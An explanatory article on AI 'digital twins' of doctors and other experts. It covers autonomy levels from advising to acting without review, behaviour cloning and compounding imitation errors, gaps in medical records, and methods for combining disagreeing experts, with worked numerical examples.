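# Digital twins of professionals: when an AI that learned from experts' decisions may decide alone

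## What is a digital twin of a professional, and when does it become a delegate?

A digital twin of a professional is an AI system built to decide or answer as a particular doctor, analyst or other expert would. For example, a family doctor may be off duty on a Saturday evening when one of her patients writes that he has run out of blood pressure tablets and needs a new prescription. Her practice runs a system trained on several thousand of her past renewal decisions. Given the patient's record, it can predict within a second or so what she would do. It is less clear whether the system should then hold the prediction until Monday, show it to the colleague on call, or send the prescription to the pharmacy.

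The system is a *professional twin*, and the doctor is its *principal*, the professional in whose place it acts. Her *peers* are other doctors in the same field whose recorded decisions the system may also have learned from. *Deferral* means passing a case to a human instead of deciding it. A *delegate* is a system that acts for a person who does not review the action first, so the twin becomes a delegate when it sends a prescription the doctor has not seen. Many delegates are not twins. For example, a rule that renews any prescription less than a year old also acts without review, but it does not copy anyone's decisions.

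### From aircraft to doctors

The phrase "digital twin" comes from engineering. According to the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), it emerged around 2010 from NASA planning work co-led by John Vickers, and built on earlier work by Grieves on managing a product from design to disposal. The NASA reports described a simulation that uses physical models, sensor readings and fleet history to "mirror the life of its flying twin". Much of the early work was about maintaining airframes and engines. The model predicts wear from sensor and inspection data, engineers act on the prediction, and the results of the next inspection are used to correct the model.

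Medicine adopted the idea for patients. A patient twin is a model of one person's body, organ or tumour on which doctors could test a treatment before giving it. *Digital twins in medicine* (Gilbert, Drummond and colleagues, 2025) reports that the concept has existed in medicine for decades without reaching day-to-day care. It cites a review that found 80 patient twins in development for clinical use, 98% of them still in preclinical phases.

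One way the term "digital twin" came to be applied to clinicians is that a simulated patient needs someone to choose the treatment. In *Optimal Treatment Selection in Sequential Systemic and Locoregional Therapy*, Tardini, Zhang and colleagues (2022) paired a model of patients with throat cancer with a model that prescribes for them. They called the pair a "patient-physician digital twin dyad" and the prescribing model a physician avatar. Heidelberg University's *HI4AI*, a research network of medical, machine-learning and psychology researchers, proposes a "digital physician twin" that would start from how clinicians think.

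The National Academies define a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system. Data from the physical counterpart must update it continually, and it must be able to predict and to inform decisions that have value. Two-way interaction is central to the definition, so the model's output also drives changes in the counterpart. The National Academies also call for checks that the code solves its equations, that the model represents the world well enough for its intended use, and that each prediction comes with a stated uncertainty. The definition includes social systems, so it doesn't rule out a twin of a person, such as a doctor, from the start.

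Most professional twins predict and inform decisions, but they would struggle to keep up with changes in the expert's judgment. One of the better described examples is a twin of Caroline Collins, a primary care physician at Emory University, which predicts whether she would prescribe one of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Goizueta Business School's *Training Innovative AI to Provide Expert Guidance on Prescription Medications* explains how she and the management professor Karl Kuhnert build it. The expert names the variables that drive the decision, usually between seven and twelve. The software then presents invented patients, including some whose variables point in opposite directions, and records what she decides. After a few days, the twin is ready to use if it matches her decisions at a rate in the high 90s or better. The school describes no later step that would update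 the twin when Collins reads a new trial or changes her mind. Tsinghua University's doctor twins come closer, because they keep adjusting to how their doctors ask questions and take notes during real consultations, according to 姚 (2026) in *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗*.

The two-way interaction is a bigger difficulty. An engine's twin takes data from the engine and its output changes that same engine, whereas a doctor's twin learns from the doctor but its output changes the patient. The interaction is two-way only if the doctor sees what the twin did and corrects it, which doesn't happen while she is away.

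### Four things under one name

People use "digital twin", "clone" and "avatar" for systems that do different jobs. An avatar has a professional's face, voice or manner. For example, Malay Mail (2026) reported that the Shanghai obstetrician Duan Tao chose textbooks, clinical cases and his own social media posts to train a double that captures his tone. The double cannot prescribe. Such a likeness is weak evidence that the system would make the same clinical decisions as the doctor.

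A predictive model has no avatar and may have no user. It takes in a patient's record and returns a prediction such as "renew, 94%". Researchers can run it on ten years of old records without affecting anyone's care.

The same model becomes an adviser when a human sees its output and then decides. Collins's twin is meant for this use. Another physician, perhaps in a rural clinic with no specialist nearby, enters the patient's details and gets a second opinion. Collins and Kuhnert both insist that the twin should work alongside a clinician and never replace one, because a person has to handle the variables that the software cannot.

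A delegate may run on the same model as the adviser and have the same error rate, but its decisions take effect without a human checking them first. If the delegate wrongly renews a prescription, the pharmacy fills it, whereas a human could have caught the same mistake in the adviser's recommendation. Testing the model alone therefore cannot show how safe the delegate is, because part of the adviser's safety came from the human.

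### Matching the person and being right

Suppose the practice's protocol requires a kidney test within the past year before anyone renews these tablets, but the off-duty doctor habitually skips the check. Her patient last had the test three years ago. A twin that copies her perfectly would renew the prescription, while a system that follows the protocol would ask for the test. Which response counts as an error depends on whether we score it against her past decisions or against the protocol.

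*Personal fidelity* is how closely a system matches one named person's decisions, whether or not they are right. *Competence* is how good its decisions are, judged by outcomes or by an independent standard. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out delegated office and professional work, makes the same distinction with an example of two analysts who read the same records but forecast different figures because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, while only one reflects the judgement of the analyst the twin represents. A faithful prediction can also reproduce that analyst's mistake. The survey recommends reporting agreement with the person separately from the quality of the work, and measuring agreement on cases kept out of training, which the person decides from comparable information. It also suggests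 using a personalised assistant that knows the analyst's preferences as a control. If the twin does no better than this assistant, it has probably not captured her judgement.

*DITTO* (Wentzel, Attia and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of system in software for head and neck cancer. The clinician can switch between two models of the physician. The "imitation" model predicts which treatment a doctor would choose, and the "optimal" model looks for the treatment with the best expected outcome. In one case study, the imitation model agreed with the treatment the patient had received, and the main factors behind its recommendation were spread to the lymph nodes and the patient's race. This agreement does not show that race should have influenced the decision.

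Aiming at competence brings a different problem, because somebody has to choose the yardstick. The prescribing model of Tardini and colleagues, which they did not intend as a copy of clinicians, learned to maximise this score:

score = survival − (feeding tube + aspiration after treatment − aspiration before treatment)

Survival counts as 1 if the patient lives at least four years after treatment and 0 otherwise. The other terms count aspiration, which is food or liquid entering the airway, and dependence on a feeding tube. With no change in aspiration, a patient who survives but needs a feeding tube scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a patient who dies within four years without needing one, though few patients would consider those results equal. On 134 test patients, the model's choices raised the predicted survival rate by 3.73%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.75% to 8.96%, which includes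 no improvement. A second model predicted the outcomes because nobody had treated patients according to the first model's advice.

Fidelity is also easy to overestimate. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI clones of individuals, warns that a model can match a population without matching the individual, a failure its own test is meant to catch. If nine in ten renewal requests are so routine that every doctor in the practice would approve them, a system that has learned only from the doctor's peers will agree with her on those nine. To be her twin, it must also match her on the tenth, which her colleagues would have decided differently.

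An outsider also can't easily check a twin's account of what someone thinks. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) considers a colleague who doubts something a twin has told them. The twin's picture of the person may be incomplete, the underlying language model may have made something up, or the colleague may not know what the person thinks. The colleague can't tell which of these explanations is right. A wrong diagnosis may eventually become apparent from the patient's condition, but a wrong account of someone's opinion can go unnoticed until that person reads it.

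### Other professions

Most of the examples so far are medical, but twins have been proposed for other professions too. Xu and colleagues discuss a manager who wants a forecast that reflects a particular analyst's judgement. Andersson and Elmqvist are designing twins of knowledge workers that relay what an absent colleague knows, but they think a twin should never commit its principal to an action. They also cite design workshops on AI copies of managers, which found that higher fidelity may unsettle people more than it reassures them. Kuhnert has been working with experts in the courts, public safety and finance, and gives the unavailable executive and the unavailable physician as typical cases.

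### A ladder of autonomy

Several arrangements fall between a twin that only gives advice and one that acts entirely alone. They differ mainly in when, or whether, a human looks at the decision.

| Rung | What the system does with the Saturday request | When a human looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advise | Shows the on-call colleague what the doctor would probably decide | Before the decision, which the colleague makes |
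| 2. Draft for approval | Prepares the prescription but does not send it | Before the action, on every case |
| 3. Act with later review | Sends the prescription | Afterwards, on every case |
| 4. Act with sampled review | Sends the prescription | Afterwards, on some cases, say one in twenty |
| 5. Act alone | Sends the prescription | Only if the system defers or somebody complains |

The twin becomes a delegate at rung 3. Other scales put an important boundary in much the same place. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades systems by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for them, and at the third of its five levels "failures become actions rather than advice". That level requires human approval, a way to reverse the action, or another way to limit the harm. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has only three levels for medicine and goes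 straight from review before any clinical action to systems that run a whole workflow with minimal oversight. Rungs 3 and 4 fall between those two levels. Even the most autonomous systems on the paper's scale pass exceptional cases to a human, so a system that acts alone can still defer.

Later review is most useful when someone can still undo the action. If the doctor finds on Monday that she would not have renewed the tablets, she can ring the patient, who has taken two of them, but she cannot take back an injection. The value of sampled review also depends on who picks the sample. Ant Group (2026), which makes the Chinese health app AQ, says physicians check an AI answer when the user asks for confirmation. This catches answers that worry users but will tend to miss mistakes that sound reassuring.

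The line between rungs 2 and 3 is less firm in practice than in the table. Wentzel and colleagues found that some clinicians tend to trust a model even when its output does not make sense. A doctor who approves two hundred drafts in an hour has only nominally reviewed them, so her system is close to being a delegate, whatever her clinic calls it.

A twin does not move up the ladder just because its model improves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its own five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from the system's capability. The practice can therefore place the same twin on different rungs for different tasks. It might let the twin request an overdue kidney test alone, renew a stable prescription with review on Monday, and only draft a change of dose.

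## How does a system learn to decide as an expert does from records of decisions?

The usual method is *imitation learning*, which trains a system to choose what experts chose in the situations on record. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, the system learns to predict the expert's decision from the recorded information. Given the off-duty doctor's old renewal decisions, for example, it would learn to predict each decision from what the record shows about the patient.

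### Behaviour cloning step by step

A programmer first turns each past request into a pair of a situation and an action. The situation, written s, is all the information the model will receive, such as the patient's age, blood pressure and months since the last kidney test. The action, written a, is what the doctor did, here either "renew" or "ask for a kidney test first". Longer episodes have to be split into several pairs. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), which covers hospital patients with a life-threatening reaction to infection, divides each patient's treatment into time steps and makes each step one pair.

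The programmer then fits a model π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the model until the doctor's actual choices come out as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss over the n pairs:

loss = −(1/n) × [log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + … + log π(aₙ|sₙ)]

The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. The loss is therefore low if the model gave high probabilities to what the doctor did, and high if it gave nearly all the probability to other actions. Minimizing this loss is the ordinary statistical method of maximum likelihood applied to clinicians, as *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) explains.

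Suppose ten past patients had normal blood pressure and an overdue kidney test. The doctor renewed for seven of them and asked the other three to have the test first. We can compare three models that differ only in the probability they give to "renew" for such patients:

| Probability of "renew" | Loss over the ten patients |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 |

The loss in the middle row is −(7 × log 0.7 + 3 × log 0.3)/10, using natural logarithms. This is the lowest possible loss, so training brings the model's prediction to 70%, the doctor's own rate. When the Saturday patient, whose test is overdue, writes in, the model returns "renew, 70%". A system that picks the most likely action then renews.

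This last step changes the doctor's behaviour. She asked for a test in three cases out of ten, but a system that always picks the likeliest action never asks for one. Choosing the action at random, with a 70% chance of "renew", would restore her overall rate, but chance would then determine which patients have the test.

Counting works here because the example has few facts. With dozens of variables, no two patients match exactly, so the model has to use decisions about similar patients. The sepsis study used k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k recorded situations most like the new one and uses what clinicians did in them. Decision trees and neural networks are common alternatives.

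### Where the decisions come from

Hospital records are the largest source. Many researchers start with MIMIC, a free collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The 2020 version covers more than 65,000 intensive-care admissions, according to *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (Khaled, Sabir and colleagues, 2025). In these records, vital signs may arrive every minute, laboratory results every hour and written notes once a day. Before training starts, somebody has to decide what the clinicians knew at each moment.

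Sometimes the records don't contain the decisions. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, wanted to predict how clinicians adjust ECMO, a machine that supports children whose heart or lungs are failing. They had records of 78 children, averaging 215 hours each, but nobody had logged the adjustments, so the researchers inferred them from changes in the data. They labelled a rise of more than 10 percentage points in the concentration of oxygen supplied from one hour to the next as "increase", a fall of more than 10 points as "decrease", and any smaller change as "same".

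They did this for four quantities, using thresholds that physicians had chosen. Clinicians set only one of the four, the oxygen concentration. The other three are measurements of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the child's blood, which can also change because the child is getting better or worse, so some of the "decisions" in the training data may not have been made by anyone.

Most hours also contain no change, so a model could score well by always predicting "same". The researchers therefore trained one model to predict whether a change would happen and another, using only the hours with a change, to predict its direction. They tested the models on each child in turn, after training them on all the others.

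Invented cases avoid the problem of missing decisions because the expert states each decision as she makes it. Collins and Kuhnert are building Collins's GLP-1 twin at Emory this way, using the Tacit Object Modeler, software that Emory Business attributes to Merlynn Intelligence Technologies. TechTarget's *Supporting GLP-1 prescribing with digital twin technology* describes the process. An interview of about 90 minutes produced 20 variables, more than Kuhnert considers usual. The team worked out how to measure each variable, and the software generated 150 to 200 invented patients for Collins to judge. The variables include sex, because the possibility of pregnancy matters to the prescription. The team left out race and socioeconomic status because it judged that neither directly affects how well a patient would respond to the drug.

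Even if all 20 variables were yes-or-no questions, they would allow about a million different patients (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and two hundred cases cover 0.02% of those. The software must therefore infer how Collins weighs the variables and assume that she weighs them in much the same way for the other patients. Because the cases are hypothetical, the team can ask about patients that hospital records rarely contain. Updating the twin is also fairly simple in principle. Kuhnert told TechTarget that it can change when new findings come in, although Collins would presumably have to judge some new cases first. The weakness of this method is that Collins isn't treating anyone, and she may decide differently about a list of 20 facts than about a patient sitting in front of her and asking for the drug.

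In physical work, decisions are recorded as movements. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, filmed people using a remote-controlled surgical robot to clip and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders. The dataset has about 20 hours of recordings, with over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladders, divided into 17 tasks such as placing the first clip. Cameras and sensors captured the scene and the position of the instruments 30 times a second. Each situation is what the cameras show at that moment, and the action is the instruments' next movement.

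The demonstrators were two non-clinical research assistants trained by a surgical resident. To get many demonstrations from one organ, they mostly used clips that did not lock and stopped before closing the scissors. The team later edited the movement data to add the closing of the blades. A robot that learns from this data therefore copies trained assistants rather than an experienced surgeon, and most of the cuts it copies are simulated.

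### Using language models

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Training one on a doctor's messages is behaviour cloning with words as the actions, and the loss is the same sum of logarithms, with one term per word (strictly, per word fragment). Suppose one word in a 100-word reply settles whether a patient gets the tablets. The other 99 terms in the loss reward the model for matching the doctor's phrasing, so a twin trained this way may sound like her long before it makes the same decisions.

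Developers have two main ways to put an expert's material into a language model. One is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on new examples and so changes its parameters. *RHealthTwin* (2025) describes PsyDT, a twin of a particular counsellor. Its developers fine-tuned a model on synthetic counselling conversations generated with GPT-4, and the resulting model can emulate the counsellor's style in new sessions. This avoids having to collect thousands of real conversations, but the model learns from GPT-4's imitation of the counsellor, including any errors in it.

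The other way is conditioning, which puts the material into the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *PersonaTwin* (2025) builds twins of people in general by giving a language model their demographic, behavioural and psychological data, then adding their earlier answers to questions about topics such as anxiety. For the family doctor, the prompt might contain the practice's protocol, thirty of her past decisions with her reasons, and the new request. If she changes her mind about kidney tests, someone can replace the old decisions the same day.

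The same approach works for tables of numbers. The best model in the ECMO study, TabPFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its makers trained it beforehand on many synthetic prediction tasks. It takes in the labelled examples together with the new case and returns probabilities in a single pass, without retraining. With only 78 patients to learn from, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues found that it beat two conventional methods on most measures and that its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy.

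Chatbot developers train models by imitation and also reward them for good answers. But Weisenthal argues that a system that chats well cannot necessarily choose treatments, and he cautions against training one to imitate medical notes.

### Imitation against outcomes

The behaviour-cloning loss does not depend on what happened to the patient. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins, which lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A system that imitates these doctors perfectly will do the same, whether or not their prescriptions prevent heart attacks.

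The alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the actions that lead to the best score. Weisenthal also describes a compromise between the two, in which the system maximises:

expected benefit to the patient − λ × distance from what clinicians usually do

The system ignores custom when λ is zero and simply imitates when λ is very large. The right value is hard to know, although doctors implicitly choose one whenever they depart from common practice to suit a particular patient.

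DITTO, the head and neck cancer software, includes both extremes, a model that imitates clinicians and an "optimal" model. It extends the patient-and-physician pair of Tardini and colleagues and covers three yes-or-no decisions: chemotherapy before radiation, chemotherapy during radiation, and surgery to remove neck lymph nodes. Wentzel and colleagues trained the imitation model on clinicians' actual decisions. For the "optimal" model, they simulated how patients would respond to different treatments and looked for the decisions that minimised a weighted mix of predicted side effects, recurrence and death. They had data on 536 patients and kept 147 of them for testing.

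| Decision | Patients who received it | Imitation model's agreement with clinicians | Agreement from always guessing the commoner choice | How often the "optimal" model recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy before radiation | 36% | 88% | 64% | Most of the time |
| Chemotherapy during radiation | 76% | 78% | 76% | 10.8% |
| Neck surgery | 21% | 81% | 79% | 19% |

The guessing column uses the treatment counts for all 536 patients, so it is only approximately comparable with results on the 147. Even so, 78% agreement on chemotherapy during radiation looks much less impressive when compared with simply giving it to everybody. But the model has learned to rank patients well. Given one patient who had this chemotherapy and one who did not, it assigns the first a higher probability 93% of the time. The weak agreement may therefore come from the probability cutoff it uses to separate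 yes from no.

Race also affects the imitation model much more than the "optimal" model. In the case study where race was one of the main factors, the patient was African American, and this added 33 percentage points to the imitation model's probability of chemotherapy during radiation. When the clinician changed only the patient's race to white, the model switched to 73% against chemotherapy. In the "optimal" model, race moved the recommendation by less than 1%.

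The "optimal" model's other recommendations are strange, however. It mostly chose chemotherapy first and then radiation alone, whereas the standard is chemotherapy during radiation. This is more likely to be because the simulated patients are misleading than because oncologists have been wrong for years. When Wentzel and colleagues tested how well their survival model ranked patients by risk, it scored between 0.52 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A system that searches for the best treatment according to such a model can easily choose one that looks best only because of the model's mistakes. Most users preferred the imitation model.

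### When small errors compound

Renewing a prescription is a single decision, but many expert tasks are sequences in which each action changes the next situation. For example, a twin might adjust a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a weekly blood test. If it sets the dose too high, the next test may show a result that never occurred in the patients of the doctor it learned from, because she would not have chosen that dose. The twin then has to decide without relevant examples, and it may well make another mistake.

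Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the bound as:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the expected total cost of the system's decisions over T steps, J(π*) is the expert's, and each step costs at most 1. The error rate ε is how often the system decides differently from the expert *in situations the expert gets into*. T is squared because the system can make an error at any of the T steps, and each error can add cost at up to T steps.

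If the warfarin twin has an error rate of 1% and, in the worst case, gets every dose wrong after its first mistake, we should expect about 0.53 wrong doses over ten weeks and 1.97 over twenty. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If a mistake in one week had no effect on the next, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The system acts, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The programmer adds the expert's answers to the training data, retrains the system and repeats the process. The bound becomes J(π*) + uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into. The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can quickly correct the mistake, u is small and the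 errors grow only in proportion to T. If the harm is permanent, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless, whereas a wrong dose of medicine can injure a patient. The doctor could correct each dose before the patient takes it, but then the twin would get no data on the blood tests that follow an overdose.

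One way around this problem is to stage mistakes where they do no harm. The surgical robot in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learned from the pig gallbladder recordings. The demonstrators had deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, such as those that follow a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the robot has two levels. From the scene, the upper level produces an instruction for the next task, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects between the two. The lower level turns the selected instruction into movement. The team also used a version of DAgger to fine-tune the upper level.

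The robot, SRT-H, successfully carried out the clipping and cutting on all eight gallbladders it was tested on, without human help. None of the eight were in its training data. Each procedure has 17 tasks, so a robot with a 99% chance of completing each one would finish only 84% of procedures. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, so it seems to have succeeded by recovering from its errors.

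The result is impressive, but eight gallbladders is a small sample. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on eight in a row. The organs were outside the body, and someone had already dissected the tissue to expose the duct and artery. Hansen and colleagues also excluded roughly 10% of the organs from the recordings because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, so the robot had no examples of the cases where a surgeon would need to be most careful. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review of studies up to March 2026, describes the wider evidence as fragmented, with few clinical studies.

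The T² bound is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that when behaviour cloning uses the logarithmic loss given above, the performance lost to errors need only grow in proportion to T, without any expert corrections, if three conditions hold. The expert must always take the same action in the same situation, the model must apply one rule at every step, and the expert's rule must be among those the model can learn. These assumptions matter because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had proved that no algorithm can avoid T² growth in general, even if it can question the expert while it learns.

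As far as her records show, the family doctor does not meet the first condition, because she renewed for seven patients but not for three others who looked the same. Foster and colleagues found that when an expert's choices vary like this, the square can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

How fast errors grow also depends on the type of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous, like the movements of a robot arm. When the system chooses from a fixed list, such as "renew" or "test", the growth is at most polynomial, for example proportional to the square of the number of steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two ways to limit error growth: having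 the robot commit to several movements at once, and collecting demonstrations from a wider range of situations, as with the staged mistakes in the gallbladder recordings. A twin that handles prescriptions has an easier problem in this respect than a surgical robot, particularly if each request is independent of the others.

### What the records leave out

More data and better algorithms will not help if the record misstates what the doctor meant. In *What's Standing in the Way of China's Medical AI Agents?* (Cui and Xu, 2026), Zhu Tongyu, vice dean of Fudan University's Shanghai Medical College, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a higher daily dose than the patient needs, because insurance limits would otherwise leave the patient without enough pills.

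Suppose a patient needs one tablet a day for 60 days, but the insurer pays for only 30 days at a time. The doctor writes "two tablets daily for 30 days" and tells the patient to take one. The record contains the double dose but not the spoken instruction. A twin trained on many such records will learn to prescribe two tablets daily, and it will match the doctor on any test that uses the same records. But a patient who gets the twin's prescription without the doctor's explanation will take two tablets a day. Zhu estimates that only about 30% of original hospital data is of high quality.

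In other cases the action is correct but part of the situation is missing. Wentzel and colleagues describe a patient for whom DITTO's imitation model predicted no chemotherapy during radiation, although the most similar patients had all received it. The clinician and researchers wondered whether the difference came from the physicians' preferences or from something in the notes that the model never saw, such as a patient having only one kidney.

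Missing information also affects how we should interpret the model's probabilities. The doctor may have asked three of those ten patients for a kidney test because she remembered that each had recently been ill. If the record included the illness, the model could get all ten decisions right. Without it, the model gives every one of them "renew, 70%". It would give the same probability if she had been inconsistent, or if the records pooled decisions by ten of her colleagues, seven who always renewed and three who always asked for the test.

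Learning from outcomes does not avoid this problem, because doctors tend to give stronger treatment to sicker patients. If the record doesn't show how sick they were, the treatment looks harmful. Statisticians call the missing factor an unmeasured confounder, and Weisenthal points out that no one can tell from the data alone whether there is one. In the DITTO case where race mattered so much, none of the similar patients who had received chemotherapy during radiation survived five years, and those who had not received it did better. The patients who received it also had larger and more aggressive tumours, which may account for the difference. The clinician could check the tumour data in that case, but records often leave out a patient's frailty or a worried phone call from his daughter.

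Invented cases are the best protection against hidden information, because Collins is given exactly the 20 variables that the software is given, but her twin then can't take account of anything else about a real patient. For decisions in the clinic, the practice could ask the doctor to note her reason whenever she departs from her usual choice or writes a dose she does not intend the patient to take. This would take a few seconds per prescription, and she would have to do it at the time, since she is unlikely to remember two years later why she wrote "two tablets daily".

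## Should the system copy one expert, many peers or neither?

Competent clinicians often decide the same case differently, so a system's decisions depend on whose records it learned from. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) built a separate model of each of 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had graded the same 60 snapshots of patient data from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six facts such as heart rate and adrenaline dose. The researchers ran the models on 2,600 records from another hospital dataset, half from patients about to leave intensive care alive and half from patients about to die there. Two consultants' models were the readiest to discharge patients and a third's was the most reluctant, so a hospital that copied the third consultant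 would keep patients whom the other two would send to a ward.

### How much do experts agree?

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two experts agree, but it looks too good when one answer is very common. Suppose the off-duty family doctor and a colleague judge the same 100 renewal requests, and each renews 90 of them. They both renew 83 and both ask for a kidney test in 3, so they agree on 86. But if each had picked 90 requests to renew at random, we would expect them to agree on 82 anyway (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

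κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the scale that Sylolypavan and colleagues use, 0.22 counts as "minimal". If the two doctors had each renewed only half of the requests and still agreed on 86% of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72, or "moderate". Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the experts, so small differences in kappa between fields don't mean much.

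Kappa between pairs of the Glasgow models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the models' errors, since 60 examples are few and the models reproduced their own consultants' grades only moderately well (scores of 0.50 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect). Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was higher on the original Glasgow data, at 0.383.

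Agreement is no better among other specialists. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, doctors looked for signs of a blocked heart artery in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.399 among five emergency specialists and 0.086 among five residents. ChatGPT 5.2 read the same recordings five times, and the kappa across its readings was only 0.494.

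People are inconsistent with themselves too. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used doctors' grades of eye photographs on a five-point scale for diabetic damage to the retina. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, while a doctor who saw a photograph again later repeated her own grade 70.7% of the time. Doctors therefore disagreed with each other in 44.6% of cases and with themselves in 29.3%, which suggests that roughly two thirds of the disagreement between doctors could be inconsistency. The rest would be stable differences in skill, training or judgement. There is no reason for a twin to copy the inconsistency, but some of the stable differences may be worth keeping.

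### What pooling cancels and what it erases

Learning from peers gives the system more data. The family doctor may have seen four patients with a rare kidney disease, while fifty colleagues have seen two hundred between them.

Pooling also cancels out individual mistakes. Guan and colleagues showed this with pictures of handwritten digits, where the right answers are known. A network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of new digits. When each label had a 50% chance of being replaced with a random wrong digit, the error rate rose only to 2.29%, and with an 80% chance it was still just 8.23%. The network could be far more accurate than the labels it learned from because the wrong labels were spread across nine digits. Even at 80%, about 20% of the labels on pictures of a 4 were "4" and only about 9% were "7", so "4" was still the best guess.

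Copying many peers cancels out their errors only if those errors are random. If every doctor in the region skips a needed kidney test, a model trained on the decisions of a thousand of them will also recommend skipping it, and will assign that recommendation high confidence.

Pooling also erases differences that have good reasons behind them. A doctor whose patients live two hours from a laboratory may be right to renew a prescription without a test when a city colleague would insist on one. If the record doesn't show the distance, the pooled model treats the two doctors as disagreeing about the same patient. Experts also weigh risks differently. *AI Expert Twin* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that is recording how the jade carver Tiecheng Zhang works, so that software can teach his judgement to learners. The software is meant to explain how another expert might make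 a different but defensible choice, for example between caution and a riskier, more expressive cut. The paper also warns against treating one expert's practice as the only valid model.

Averaging can even turn two sound treatments into an unsound one. Suppose ten specialists consider the same patient with an early throat tumour. Five would give 66 gray of radiation (the gray is the unit of dose) and not operate. The other five would remove the tumour and give no radiation. A system that predicts a dose d by minimising the squared error over all ten will minimise:

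5 × (66 − d)² + 5 × (0 − d)²

The minimum is at d = 33. If the system decides about surgery separately and breaks the tie with "no", the patient gets half the radiation and no operation. None of the ten specialists would have chosen this plan, and it could easily fail to control the tumour.

Voting on each part of a plan has the same weakness. If one doctor recommends surgery, another radiation and a third chemotherapy, each treatment loses two votes to one and the patient gets nothing. Treating each complete plan as a single action fixes this. The system would then give the two throat cancer plans a probability of 50% each, and either choice would be sound.

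### Voting, weighting and modelling each expert

A *majority vote** over complete plans is the simplest way to combine experts. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But the vote gives a careless doctor the same weight as a careful one, and Sylolypavan and colleagues found that majority voting consistently produced worse models than other approaches. They also found no "super expert" to follow instead. In most cases, the best models came from a consensus of only those consultants whose grades a model could learn well. This is promising, but consultants whose grades are easy to learn are consistent and may still be wrong. The test was also indirect, because the consultants had graded how ill patients were, while the researchers scored the models on how well they predicted who was discharged or died.

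Another approach is to *weight experts by estimated reliability*, even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It takes the majority answer as a first guess, estimates how often each doctor departs from it, and then works out the answers again with more weight on the doctors who seem reliable. It repeats these steps until the answers settle. Suppose it has concluded that one doctor is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and that half of all patients have the disease. If the first doctor says a patient has the disease and the others disagree, the odds are:

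(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 : 0.036 = 4 : 1

The calculation favors the reliable doctor's answer, with a probability of 80%. It assumes that the doctors err independently. If most of them share a bad habit, a doctor who practices correctly will look unreliable, and the method will give her answers less weight.

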